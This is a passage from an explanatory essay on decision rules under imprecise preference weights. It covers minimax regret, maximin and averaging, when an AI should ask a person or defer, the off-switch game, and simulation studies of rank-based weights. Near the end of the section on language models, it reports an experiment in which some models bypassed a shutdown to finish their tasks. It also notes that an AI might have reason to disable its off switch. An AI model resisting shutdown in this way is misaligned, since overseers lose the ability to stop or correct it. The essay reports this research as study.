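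Other people's choices can provide information about a person's weights that the person's own answers don't. A hierarchical model treats each person's weights as a draw from a population, estimates the population from many people's choices, and then narrows that estimate using the person's own answers. If similar authorities whose weights fit the same two answers had an average w of 0.45, the clinic system would have a reason to prefer B. This works only if the others faced choices that revealed more about their weights than the clinic's two comparisons do, and if the person resembles them. When both conditions hold, this method is the best answer to the objection that the distribution is arbitrary, because someone could check the distribution against new choices.

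### Between the average and the worst case

Some rules fall between optimism and caution. Hurwicz's rule scores an option as α times its highest value plus (1 − α) times its lowest. In the clinic, A scores 0.3 + 0.5α and C scores 0.42, so the rule picks C when α is below 0.24, A when it is above, and never B. Salo and Hämäläinen's "central values" rule, which uses the midpoint of each option's range, is Hurwicz's rule with α = 0.5. The person's tradeoffs don't determine α, which expresses how optimistic the chooser wants to be.

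Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced a similar compromise to reward learning, where earlier methods had mostly planned for either a single estimated reward or the worst one. Their rule maximises

λ · (average value) + (1 − λ) · (average value over the worst cases).

The second term is the *conditional value at risk*. If the worst cases are the worst tenth of the distribution and w is uniform, A scores 0.325 on this term, the average of w between 0.3 and 0.35, and C scores 0.42. Choosing C over A gives up 0.13 of average value to gain 0.095 in the worst tenth. This is worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.42. If lotteries are allowed, the best choice under the rule is the mixture of A and B that is worth 0.5 at every weight when λ is below about 0.78, and plan A when λ is higher.

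In one experiment, a factory had to decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Waiting had a low average cost but occasionally a very high one. With λ at 1, the program never replaced the parts. With λ at 0, it always replaced them in the last of four stages and sometimes in the second and third. In a second experiment, the program saw one demonstration on a small grid, which stayed on white cells and avoided red ones. With λ at 0, the program still took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might be bad too. When Brown and colleagues instead measured its performance relative to the demonstrator's, the program avoided red cells completely with λ at 0. The choice of zero point can change the maximin option, and it also matters here whenever λ is below 1.

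The method did better than two older methods on average and worst-case return. But Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the same distribution of rewards that theirs optimised for, so the comparison shows that the optimisation works but doesn't show whether the distribution was right.

They let users set λ to match their tolerance for risk, and suggest more caution for a self-driving car than for a robot vacuum cleaner. Users must also decide how much of the distribution counts as the worst cases. People may find λ hard to interpret, but a health authority could judge directly whether gaining 0.095 in the worst tenth is worth losing 0.13 on average, especially if the system translates both figures into days of waiting.

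## Asking the person or leaving the decision to them

For the four clinic plans, maximin picks C, minimax regret picks A, and averaging picks A or B depending on the distribution. The person's two answers don't show which rule to use, but no rule would be needed if the person said whether they prefer A or B. This suggests another view, that the AI should ask the person again when the evidence leaves a choice open.

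The main argument for this view is that the person is the best source of the missing information. A uniform distribution or a worst-case rule relies instead on a convention or an attitude to loss that the person never chose. The main argument against it is that people have limited time and patience. In the heart transplant study, people who quit the survey did so after about eight questions on average. An AI that asked its user about every open choice would soon stop getting answers, so it has to judge when an answer is worth the user's time.

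### Asking, deferring and waiting

An AI can ask a question whose answer narrows the feasible region. The clinic system might ask whether the person would rather cut the average wait by 15 days or close half the gap between districts. If they choose the shorter wait, w is at least 0.5 and plan A is best. The answer also limits the weights in later decisions, as long as the scales stay the same.

In *deferral*, the system leaves only the present decision to the person, who picks from the plans it shows them. The person may know something the system doesn't, such as that a clinic is about to close, so the system may learn less about their weights from this choice than from their answer to a hypothetical question.

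A *safe default* is what the system does until the person replies. Suppose the chosen plan will run for a year and the health authority's board takes a month to decide. Today's service scores 0 on both criteria, so if the clinic keeps it for that month, patients lose up to a twelfth of 0.8, or about 0.067, compared with the best plan. If the clinic runs plan C that month instead, they lose at most 0.032. But C is a safe default only if the clinic can easily undo it. If C would mean moving staff who couldn't move back, keeping today's service might be safer. The system also needs a deadline, or the default may become permanent because nobody replied.

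### Using regret to choose the question

Minimax regret can guide what a system asks as well as what it chooses. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Find the option whose largest regret is smallest, and the rival that causes this regret.
2. If the regret is below a tolerance set in advance, stop and carry out the option.
3. Otherwise, ask the person to choose between the option and the rival.
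4. Remove the weights that contradict the answer and return to step 1.

In the clinic, the system first finds plan A, whose largest regret is 0.36, against plan B. It then asks the person to choose between the two. Choosing A shows that w is at least 0.5, and choosing B shows that it is at most 0.5. In either case, the chosen plan is best at every remaining weight, so the largest regret falls to zero.

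The tolerance matters more when the options are closer. Suppose C scored 0.52 on both criteria. It would then have the smallest maximum regret, 0.28, measured against A, so the system would ask the person to compare A with C. If they preferred A, w would be at least 0.52 and the system could stop. If they preferred C, w would lie between 0.3 and 0.52, where B has a maximum regret of only 0.036. A system with a tolerance of 0.05 would then run B, although the person has just chosen C over A. With a tolerance of 0.01, it would also ask them to compare B with C.

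The procedure ignores any uncertainty about the weights that doesn't affect the current choice, so it can work with few questions even when people's preferences have many unknown parameters.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested a version of it on their rental-car problem. Each car has 26 attributes, but people can compare only about five or six at a time, so most of their questions concern a few attributes with the rest held fixed. For some of these, the person says which of two combinations they prefer, and for others, whether they would take a given combination over a gamble between the best and the worst one. With simulated customers, most of their strategies cut the minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. The strategy that used only simple comparisons did worse overall but worked well for the first ten or so questions. No strategy brought regret to zero without some questions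 about whole cars.

Benabbou and colleagues ask people to compare only complete options, which they consider easier to judge. This also avoids assuming that preferences about one part of an option are independent of the rest. On route-planning problems with 300 cities and seven objectives, their method needed at most 25 questions, while an earlier method needed 30 to 60 on smaller problems.

### Preparing for the least helpful answers

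The four-step procedure looks only at the current option and its strongest rival. Vayanos and colleagues instead judge a list of questions by the recommendation it will lead to if the answers turn out to be as unhelpful as possible. For maximin, the problem is

maximise over lists of questions: the minimum over possible answers of: the maximum over options x of: the minimum of v(x, w) over the weights that remain.

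For regret, every maximum becomes a minimum and every minimum a maximum, and regret replaces value.

They prove that scoring even one list of questions is NP-hard, even if there are only two options to recommend, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP. Part of the difficulty is that ten two-way comparisons have 1,024 possible patterns of answers. Choosing the best list is harder still. In their tests on random data, they estimated that scoring every possible list of three questions would take a computer about 73 years on average.

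Their program avoids most of this work with a form of constraint generation that adds unhelpful answer patterns one at a time. Finding three questions took about half an hour on average, and finding ten took a little over two hours. This method is for questions fixed in advance, as in a paper survey. If the system can see each answer before asking the next question, Vayanos and colleagues choose every question as if it were the last, which takes less than a second.

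They compared this one-at-a-time method with random questions and four earlier methods, using maximin and 50 simulated people for each dataset. They scored the guaranteed value on a scale where 0 is the guarantee before any questions and 1 is the guarantee with full knowledge of the weights. After ten questions, the lowest score among the simulated people averaged 0.91 with their method. Random questions came second with 0.54, ahead of methods designed to shrink the region or sharpen the estimate of the weights, so shrinking the region quickly evidently does not ensure a better worst case.

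However, their method was built to maximise the guaranteed value. They also recorded where the recommended option ranked in each simulated person's true preferences. On this measure, one of the earlier methods did slightly better after ten questions, with an average rank of 4.0 against 4.3, though its worst ranks were lower.

The housing test used records of 22,165 unsheltered single adults to estimate how 25 possible allocation policies would perform. Each policy was a small decision tree that used survey answers to assign people to permanent supportive housing, short-term rental help, or services without housing. Seventeen attributes described each policy: the number of people still housed after a year, two measures of how easy the policy was to interpret, and 14 measures of fairness between groups defined by race, gender and age.

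Under minimax regret, one well-chosen question left a lower worst-case regret than ten random questions usually did. When the system chose questions one at a time, seven were enough to find the best of the 25 policies for simulated officials who answered without error. When the simulated officials made errors, the system recommended a policy that ranked sixth or better. No real officials took part, so the test shows that a few questions can be enough if officials' preferences fit the additive model, but it doesn't show that real officials' preferences fit that model.

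### Questions to real people about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues questioned real people. They also had a different aim, which was to learn weights accurately enough to reuse them when the available allocation policies change.

A typical question compared two possible results of a national heart allocation policy on six criteria. In one example, the second result had 0.7 more life years per donor and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than the first, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either result or say that the two were too close to call.

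The algorithm has two phases. In the first, which lasts at most 30 questions, each answer cuts the feasible region near its centre. This works well at the start but can stall before the region is small enough.

The second phase finds a person's weights by finding their favourite result. Among results of the same overall size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared scores, a person with additive preferences will like best the one whose scores are in proportion to their weights. The program starts with millions of candidate results, minus any that the first phase ruled out. It repeatedly draws a small sample, has the person rank it through pairwise comparisons, and removes every candidate that the ranking shows can't be the favourite.

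The 26 people who finished the survey answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. In simulations, the two-phase method needed fewer questions than one based on minimax regret to reach the same accuracy. But a regret-based method can normally stop as soon as one option is good enough, even if the weights are uncertain, so the two-phase method isn't necessarily better for a single decision. The two-phase method needed about as many questions as another recent algorithm but had 30 per cent less error when the simulated answers were noisy.

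Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting objective. They tested the policy in a simulation based on real US transplant data from April to December 2019, and compared it with an ideal allocation made with full knowledge of future donors and patients.

| Policy | Share of the ideal value |
|---|---|
| Trained on the participants' weights | 0.95 |
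| Always choose the patient with the most predicted life years gained | 0.92 |
| Current US policy | 0.66 |

The questions explain little of the gap between 0.66 and 0.95, because the simple life-years rule reaches 0.92 without using any of the participants' weights. The new policy improves on that rule mostly in fairness. For example, it gave transplants to 66.2 per cent of patients from disadvantaged communities, compared with 60.8 per cent under the simple rule. The ratios also measure success by the weights of 26 people recruited through academic communities, and other groups might give different weights.

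### What a question is worth

To decide whether to ask a question, a system must estimate the burden of asking and compare it with the benefit of the answer. In the clinic, the question "A or B?" settles the choice if the person answers correctly, but the benefit of settling it depends on the decision rule. The table puts the burden of asking on the same scale as value and treats it as the same at every weight.

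| Rule | Result without asking | Result after asking | Most the system should pay | The same, if it may use a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Lowest value 0.42 | Lowest value 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret 0.36 | Largest regret 0 | 0.36 | 0.216 |
| Uniform average | Average value 0.55 | Average value 0.622 | 0.072 | 0.072 |

Under maximin, the question has little value because the worst case after an answer is w = 0.5, where A and B are equally good and knowing which is better doesn't help. The only gain is that the system no longer has to settle for C. If it can use a lottery between A and B, it already has a guarantee of 0.5, so the question has no value. Vayanos and colleagues prove more generally that no number of questions can improve the maximin guarantee if the available options form a convex set, as they do when the system can use any lottery. This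 follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that even someone who knew the weights exactly could not beat that guarantee when the weights are least favourable.

This is a serious weakness in maximin as a guide to when to ask. A system that can randomise has no reason under maximin to ask, even if asking has no drawbacks and the answer could raise the value of the clinic's service from 0.5 to 0.8. The proof doesn't apply to regret. In the clinic, even the best lottery leaves a maximum regret of 0.216, and a correct answer to "A or B?" reduces that to zero.

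Minimax regret has the opposite fault. It bases the value of asking on the single weight at which the answer would help most, however unlikely that weight is. A system using it would accept a loss of up to 0.36 to ask, even if it were almost sure that w was above 0.5. This limit also depends on the unit used to measure regret. If the unit is days of waiting, the system picks B when it can't ask, and should accept a loss of up to about 20 days to find out whether A is better.

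The uniform average takes account of how likely the answer is to change the plan. Without asking, the system would run A, so the answer matters only if w is below 0.5, which has a probability of 40 per cent. B is better by 0.18 on average in those cases, so the answer is worth 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.072. This is the soundest of the three ways to value the answer when evidence supports the distribution. A uniform distribution lacks that support, and the four conventions compared earlier give values between 0.026 and 0.082. The system should ask under all four if asking causes a loss of 0.02, and under none if the loss is 0.1.

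The best question to ask can also depend on the decision rule. A person's choice between a gain of 0.4 in waiting time and a gain of 0.6 in equality shows whether w is above or below 0.6. Knowing this is worth 0.18 under minimax regret and 0.054 under a uniform average. It is worth nothing under maximin without lotteries, because if w is below 0.6, the best guarantee is still 0.42. Vayanos and colleagues found similar differences on random data, where questions chosen for maximin gave better guarantees and those chosen for minimax regret gave lower regret. A designer should therefore choose the decision rule before the questions.

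### The off-switch game

Whether an AI should let a person overrule it is closely related to whether it should ask a question. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study an AI that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The AI is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can act immediately, switch itself off (a value of 0), or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

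If the person always decides correctly, the action goes ahead exactly when U is above zero. The gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two choices, is then the smaller of two amounts:

- the average of U over the cases where it is positive, multiplied by their probability
- the average of −U over the cases where it is negative, multiplied by their probability.

This gain is never below zero, and it is above zero whenever the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative. An AI that is fairly sure its action is good therefore still does best to leave the off switch alone.

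The clinic fits this model if the system proposes plan A and the clinic runs plan B when the person says no. U is then the value of A minus the value of B. If w is uniformly distributed, the two amounts are 0.162 and 0.072, so deferring gains 0.072. This equals the value of asking "A or B?" under a uniform average, because in both cases the system gains by learning the sign of U.

The result depends on the person being good at deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving. For a person who makes mistakes, and an AI whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

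gain from deferring = σ² × (sensitivity) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled).

Sensitivity measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, averaged over the AI's belief about that value. The last term is the loss the AI would expect if the person overruled it at random. A person who ignores the action's value has zero sensitivity, so deferring to them can only do harm. A sensitive person can help the AI more when it is more uncertain about the action's value.

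Making an AI more uncertain about a person's preferences can make it defer more, but it can also make the AI less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerated uncertainty did more harm when there were more possible actions, because an AI has to know something about a person's preferences to pick a proposal worth showing them. The researchers also point out that the person is the AI's only source of information in this game. If the AI could learn about the person's preferences in some other way, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

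### Why a single estimate never leads to deferral

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the AI learns the person's preferences. The person first sends the AI a message comparing options. The AI uses these comparisons to form a probability distribution over the person's utility function, then decides whether to carry out a new option, keep the status quo, or defer to the person. The person's choices contain random noise, so the person may confuse options of similar value.

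| | Person always chooses correctly | Person makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| AI is certain of the person's utility | Deferring is as good as acting | Deferring is never best |
| AI is uncertain | Deferring is always best | Deferring is best if the information gained outweighs the mistakes |

Penalising an AI for each message it sends makes deferral less attractive, because deferring requires one more message. An AI that is certain of the person's utility then never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise the AI for contacting them. They also note that comparisons don't give utility an absolute scale, so the penalty has to be set relative to the value of some option, such as the status quo.

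In each of 1,000 simulations, the AI received 30 noisy comparisons. One version of the AI kept only its best estimate of the person's utility and never deferred to the person. Three other versions kept an approximate distribution over that utility and sometimes deferred, and these three made similar decisions.

The single-estimate result follows from the mathematics, so the simulations illustrate the theorem and aren't separate evidence for it. The clinic example shows why a single estimate, such as the centroid w = 0.55, is enough to choose a plan but not to decide whether to ask. A is better than B at that weight, so a system that treats 0.55 as certain will calculate no benefit from asking, and a loss if the person might make a mistake or asking has any drawback. A system therefore has to keep the whole region, or a distribution over it, to judge when to ask.

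### When the person may choose wrongly

Suppose the clinic system lets the person choose between A and B, and they pick the worse plan with probability e. Deferring also adds a loss of 0.05, roughly what patients lose if today's service continues for another month. At a given weight, the regret from deferring is e times the difference between A and B, plus 0.05. The difference is largest, at 0.54, when w = 0.8, so the largest regret is 0.54e + 0.05. The table shows how low e has to be for deferral to be the better choice.

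| Rule | Deferring beats the best single plan if | Deferring beats the best lottery if |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | e is below about 0.53 | Never |
| Minimax regret | e is below about 0.57 | e is below about 0.31 |
| Uniform average | e is below about 0.09 | e is below about 0.09 |

Two of these limits are above one half, so a system that must otherwise choose one plan would defer even to someone who is wrong more often than right. The person is then useful only as a source of randomness. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would have a largest regret of 0.27, or 0.32 with the penalty for deferring, still below A's 0.36. Since a system can toss a coin without asking anyone, the limit of 0.31 is the more sensible one for minimax regret.

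Assuming a constant error rate is pessimistic, because people mostly confuse options that are close in value. In the Boltzmann model of noisy choice, with β at 5, the person picks the worse plan about 6 per cent of the time when the difference in value is 0.54. The expected regret from such mistakes peaks at about 0.056, when the difference is about 0.26 and the person chooses wrongly about 22 per cent of the time. Adding the 0.05 penalty for consulting them gives about 0.106, far below the best lottery's 0.216. With a uniform average, the same mistakes reduce the benefit of deferring from 0.072 to 0.029, which is less than the penalty. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours consulting this person, but the uniform average does not.

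The heart transplant study gives a rough idea of how often people answer wrongly. After the main survey, each participant answered ten more random questions. The fitted weights agreed with 80 per cent of the choices, excluding answers of "too close to call". Agreement rose to 93.6 per cent if the weights only had to come within 0.1 of favouring the person's choice, so most disagreements were about results that the weights rated as nearly equal. The disagreements could reflect human error, poorly fitted weights, or preferences that aren't additive, so 20 per cent is only a rough guide to the rate of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add that people forced to choose between options they can't compare may answer differently each time, and so look less rational than they are.

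A mistaken answer does more harm when the system treats it as a firm constraint. Zilberstein and colleagues allow for mistakes with a margin δ. If the person chooses A over B, the system concludes only that A is worth at least B's value minus δ. In the clinic, with a margin of 0.05, an answer of "A" raises the lower limit on w to about 0.47 instead of 0.5, and A's largest regret is 0.05 instead of zero. This small regret is usually worth accepting because it keeps the right weights in the region when the person misjudges a close choice.

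### Language models and the decision to ask

An AI could also predict the person's answer instead of asking. In the heart transplant study, language models were less accurate at this than the fitted weights. On the ten extra questions, the best model was right 73.1 per cent of the time without the weights and 79.2 per cent with them as a guide, while the weights alone were right 82.3 per cent of the time. These figures cover only the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices in writing. Even after about 40 answers from a person, a model's guess was a poor substitute for asking another question when the stakes were high.

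A model could be wrong about a fifth of the time and still be a good assistant if it could identify its doubtful predictions and ask the person about them. The study's fitted weights were much more reliable when two results differed clearly in value, so a system could act on clear differences and ask about close ones. A better test would be to ask only when the feasible region includes weights at which the wrong option would be much worse, because a wrong choice does the least harm when the results are close.

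Even an AI that knows when it should defer may not do so. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed the shutdown to finish the tasks. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than when it was in the user's message. The experiment used 2025 models and tested whether they followed an explicit instruction, not whether they noticed an unclear preference. Still, the results show that a designer can't assume a model will leave a decision to a person just because it has been told to.

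## How often each rule finds the best option

A system that can't reach the person still has to choose an option. Supporters of averaging say that maximin and minimax regret give up too much value in this case, because those rules guard against weights that are unlikely to be right. Decision analysts have tried to measure the loss by simulation. They invent a person with exact weights, apply each rule using only partial information about those weights, and check how good the chosen option is under the exact weights.

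### One simulated problem

Barron and Barrett set the pattern in 1996, in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*. Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, used the same method to compare four rules. In their simulation, a rule sees all the scores but knows only the order of the weights. Each problem has three steps:

1. Draw every score at random between 0 and 1, then stretch each criterion's scores so that the best option on it scores 1 and the worst scores 0.
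2. Draw the "true" weights uniformly from all those that sum to 1, and rank them. For three criteria, this means cutting a line of length 1 at two random points and using the lengths of the pieces.
3. Give the rule the scores and the ranking, and compare its choice with the option that has the highest value at the true weights.

If the rule chooses the option that is best at the true weights, it scores a *hit*. If not, the loss is the difference in value between the two options, which is the rule's regret at the true weights.

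Suppose the cuts fall at 0.3 and 0.9. The pieces are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 long, so the true weights, from largest to smallest, are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows a problem with three options.

| Option | Scores | Value at the true weights | Value at the centroid | Lowest value | Highest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 0, 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Q | 0.5, 0.6, 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
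| R | 0, 1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The rank-order centroid, minimax regret and the central values rule all pick P, the best option. The central values rule uses the midpoint between an option's lowest and highest values. Maximin picks Q and loses 0.05.

An option's lowest and highest values are easy to find here because each occurs at one of the region's three corners. The values at the corners are the option's score on the top criterion, its average score on the top two, and its average score on the top three. For Q, these are 0.5, 0.55 and 0.7.

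### Results when only the order of the weights is known

Sarabando and Dias ran 5,000 problems at each of 15 sizes, with 5, 10 or 15 criteria and between 5 and 50 options.

| Rule | Mean hit rate |
|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 0.81 |
| Maximin | 0.67 |
| Minimax regret | 0.64 |
| Central values | 0.63 |

When the centroid missed the best option, it usually came close. Its choice was one of the two best options in at least 90 per cent of problems. Two other rules, equal weights and picking the option with the highest possible value, did consistently worse than these four.

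All four rules found the best option less often when there were more options, but the centroid's hit rate fell more slowly. Adding criteria slightly helped the centroid and hurt the other three, probably because those three depend on extreme weights, which become very rare in the draws as criteria are added. With five criteria, the top one has more than half of the total weight in about 31 per cent of draws. With 15 criteria, this happens in fewer than one draw in a thousand. But the region still includes the corner that puts all the weight on the top criterion, and that corner can determine what a cautious rule chooses.

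### Short lists and tolerances

A rule can also produce a short list for someone to examine. The centroid's top two options included the best one in about 90 per cent of problems, and its top three included it in about 95 per cent. The other rules needed longer lists, especially in large problems. In the clinic, the centroid's top two plans are A and B, so a system that showed the person both would always include the best plan.

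Sarabando and Dias also tested two ways to shortlist options using a tolerance, an amount of value small enough to ignore. They call an option *quasi-optimal* if its largest regret is no more than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.10, they found one or two such options in 17 to 44 per cent of problems, depending on problem size, and the best option was among them more than 90 per cent of the time. A tolerance of 0.05 usually excluded every option, and 0.20 allowed weaker ones.

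The second test instead removes any option that another option *quasi-dominates*. Option y quasi-dominates x if x never beats y by more than the tolerance, but y beats x by more than that at some feasible weight. With a tolerance of 0.10, this test removed more than three quarters of the options in almost all cases and left a single option in 21 to 45 per cent of cases. The best option survived more than 90 per cent of the time at every size but one. Occasionally the test removes every option, because three options can quasi-dominate one another in a circle.

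Sarabando and Dias suggest looking for quasi-optimal options first and, if there are none, removing the quasi-dominated ones. At a tolerance of 0.10, no clinic plan is quasi-optimal, since even A has a maximum regret of 0.36. Testing for quasi-dominance then removes only D, which B dominates anyway. At 0.15, the test would also remove C, because C is never more than 0.12 better than A, while A can be 0.38 better than C. Whoever decides whether to keep C can therefore ask whether a loss of 0.12 would matter to patients.

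The centroid found the best option more often than minimax regret did, but it doesn't show how much the person could lose by accepting its choice. Sarabando and Dias therefore recommend checking that loss with the tolerance tests or the largest regret.

### Intervals and ranked scores

Partial information can also take the form of imprecise statements about ratios. In *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)*, Salo and Hämäläinen (2001) ran an earlier simulation for a method that uses such statements. In their later review, they report that rules based on central values tended to have the lowest expected loss. They call this conclusion tentative, partly because it assumed that the options' scores were uncorrelated.

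They also criticise how such simulations create intervals. The analyst takes the true ratio between two weights, then multiplies and divides it by the same factor to get the limits. If the true ratio is 2 and the factor is 1.5, the limits are 3 and 1.33. The true ratio is therefore always at the same central point of the interval, and can be recovered by multiplying the limits together and taking the square root. This may explain why rules that stay near the middle did well. A real person's limits need not be symmetrical around the true ratio. The clinic's limits of 0.3 and 0.8, for instance, depend on which two comparisons the person happened to answer.

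A follow-up, *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information* (Sarabando and Dias, 2010), supposes that people can also only rank the options on each criterion. One method spaces the scores evenly, so that four options score 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In another, people also rank the gaps between neighbouring options, and the centroid formula sets the size of each gap. All three rows below use centroid weights, with 5 to 15 criteria and 5 to 15 options.

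| Information about the scores | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Exact scores | 80–88% |
| Options and gaps ranked | 79–84% |
| Options ranked only | 71–76% |

Ranking the gaps recovers most of what the missing scores would have added. This suggests that for an AI with only rough forecasts of what its plans will do, a few questions about the size of differences may be nearly as useful as exact scores. The result assumes that people rank the gaps without error.

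### How the draw decides the winner

The centroid's low average loss follows from the design of these experiments. When the draws are uniform over the region, the option with the highest value at the centroid also has the highest average value, so no rule that uses only the scores and the ranking can have a lower average loss.

The best rule on several other measures is also known in advance. By definition, maximin gives the best worst-case value and minimax regret gives the smallest worst-case regret. A rule that picks the option that is best in the largest share of the region has the highest hit rate. The simulations therefore can't establish which rule is right, but they do show how much the rules' results differ. If the uniform assumption holds and only the order of the weights is known, choosing by maximin or minimax regret instead of the centroid lowers the chance of finding the best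 option by about 15 percentage points.

Sarabando and Dias justify the uniform draw on the usual ground that nothing is known beyond the ranking. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, object that this draw favours the centroid and that nobody knows how people's weights are distributed. A person who divides 100 points among the criteria may have weights like those in the uniform draw, but one who rates each criterion separately from 0 to 100, leaving the analyst to divide by the total, may have much more even weights. With 12 criteria, the top weight averages about 0.26 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

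In *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2017), switching from one draw to the other reverses the ranking of the formulas. The table gives the hit rates for 12 criteria and 12 options. The *sum reciprocal* formula mixes the rank sum with weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The paper's version of the Simos method makes the weights fall in equal steps.

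| Formula | Uniform draw | Each weight drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 83.4% | 73.4% |
| Sum reciprocal | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Simos | 72.5% | 87.7% |
| Equal weights | 45.7% | 58.7% |

With three criteria and three options, the choice of formula mattered much less. Every formula that used the ranking came within about two points of the best one under either draw.

Other studies fit this pattern. Roberts and Goodwin, in *Weight approximations in multi-attribute decision models* (2002), gave the top criterion 100 points and drew the others separately between 0 and 100. Danielson and Ekenberg report that the rank sum then beat the centroid. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Criteria Rank-Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2016) compared how accurately five formulas estimated the weights. On average, the rank sum was best when the weights came from a uniform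 distribution, the centroid when they came from an exponential one, and a third formula when they came from a normal one. The exponential result makes sense because independent exponential draws, once divided by their total, are spread uniformly over all the weights that sum to 1, which is the distribution the centroid assumes.

These later comparisons leave out maximin and minimax regret, so they don't show whether those cautious rules fall less far behind when the weights are drawn differently. They may not, because drawing the weights separately makes them more equal, and so still further from the extreme case where the top criterion has all the weight.

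In the clinic, though, the average loss from caution depends on how the tradeoff is drawn from its range. Maximin chooses C, whose average value is 0.13 lower than A's if w is uniform, but only 0.05 lower if the value of closing the gap, measured in days of waiting, is uniform.

Extra information from the person improved the results more than a better formula did. In the 2016 study, Danielson and Ekenberg let people say whether one criterion was slightly, clearly or much more important than the next. Averaged over both draws, the centroid's hit rate was 81.3 per cent and the sum reciprocal's was 82.8 per cent. A version of the sum reciprocal that used the extra statements reached 86.9 per cent. The simulation assumed that these statements matched the true weights, so it did not measure how accurately people can make such statements.

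### Rare large losses

A miss by 0.001 lowers a hit rate as much as a miss by 0.4, although cautious rules are meant to prevent the second kind of error. The 2010 follow-up by Sarabando and Dias is more informative because it also gives losses. With five criteria, five options and exact scores, the centroid missed the best option in 15 per cent of problems. The listed average loss is 0.059 and the largest is 0.42.

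The average loss of 0.059 almost certainly covers only the misses. If it covered all the problems, the average miss would have lost 0.39, barely less than the largest loss among 5,000 problems. If it covers only the misses, the average loss over all problems is about 0.009, and the largest loss is more than 40 times that. With 15 criteria and 15 options, the largest loss was still 0.16.

These figures show that a rule with a good hit rate can occasionally do badly, but not that another rule would have avoided the bad results. Sarabando and Dias give no losses for maximin or minimax regret on the same problems. Maximin might not have helped, because it is not based on regret. In the clinic, it picks C, whose largest regret is slightly higher than A's.

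Random scores also make choices easier than many real ones. When the scores are independent, some options do well on most criteria and dominate many others. Sarabando and Dias found that the share of dominated options rose quickly as the number of options increased. In a real decision, somebody has often removed the weak options already. The rest tend to be good on one criterion and poor on another, like plans A and B, and the right choice between them depends heavily on the weights. Simulations with independent scores contain too few of these conflicts to show how the rules handle them.

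The results for rankings may not carry over to other regions either. Sarabando and Dias expect that the centroid may lose some of its appeal when the constraints are more general, and suggest that the tolerance tests may be less affected.

### An experiment with real people's weights

A better test would use real people's weights instead of randomly generated ones. Researchers would ask each participant enough questions to estimate their weights closely, then work out the range of weights consistent with only the first few answers. The options would come from real decisions, so the correlations between their scores would be real too. Every rule would choose from the same list, and the researchers would measure its loss using the weights estimated from all the participant's answers. They would report the average loss, the average over the worst 5% of cases, and the largest loss.

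The researchers could run the averaging rule twice, once with a uniform distribution over the region and once with a distribution fitted to the other participants. If the fitted version had the lowest average loss and its worst losses were no larger than those of minimax regret, there would be little reason to use minimax regret on similar problems. If minimax regret greatly reduced the worst losses but slightly raised the average, a health authority could decide whether that was worth it. The elicited weights could be biased, so the researchers should also ask participants to choose directly between some of the recommended options.

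Several studies have used parts of this design. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (Burk and Nehring, 2023) compared the weights from eight formulas with a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited in real decisions. The sum reciprocal formula came closest on average, on all four measures of closeness. For three criteria, it gives weights of about 0.52, 0.30 and 0.17, compared with 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 for the centroid, which is the average of uniformly drawn weights that fit the ranking. Real weights therefore seem to be more even than a uniform draw implies. This counts against the uniform distribution but not against averaging, which can use a distribution based on such data. Sureeyatanapas (2016) also tested rank-based formulas on real decision data. Both studies compared ways of turning a ranking into weights,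 but neither compared cautious rules with averaging.

The housing study by Vayanos and colleagues uses realistic options and applies both maximin and minimax regret, but its officials are simulated. The heart transplant study surveyed real people but didn't use their answers to compare decision rules. Researchers could make that comparison without a new survey. They could use each participant's first ten answers to build a region of possible weights, then score every rule's choice using the weights fitted to all of that participant's answers. With only 26 participants, they could roughly compare average losses but learn little about rare large ones.

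## Whether the feasible region contains the right weights

Simulations like those of Sarabando and Dias can't show what happens when the person's information is wrong, because they give every rule the true ranking of the weights. Real people make mistakes, and a guarantee computed over a region doesn't cover weights outside it.

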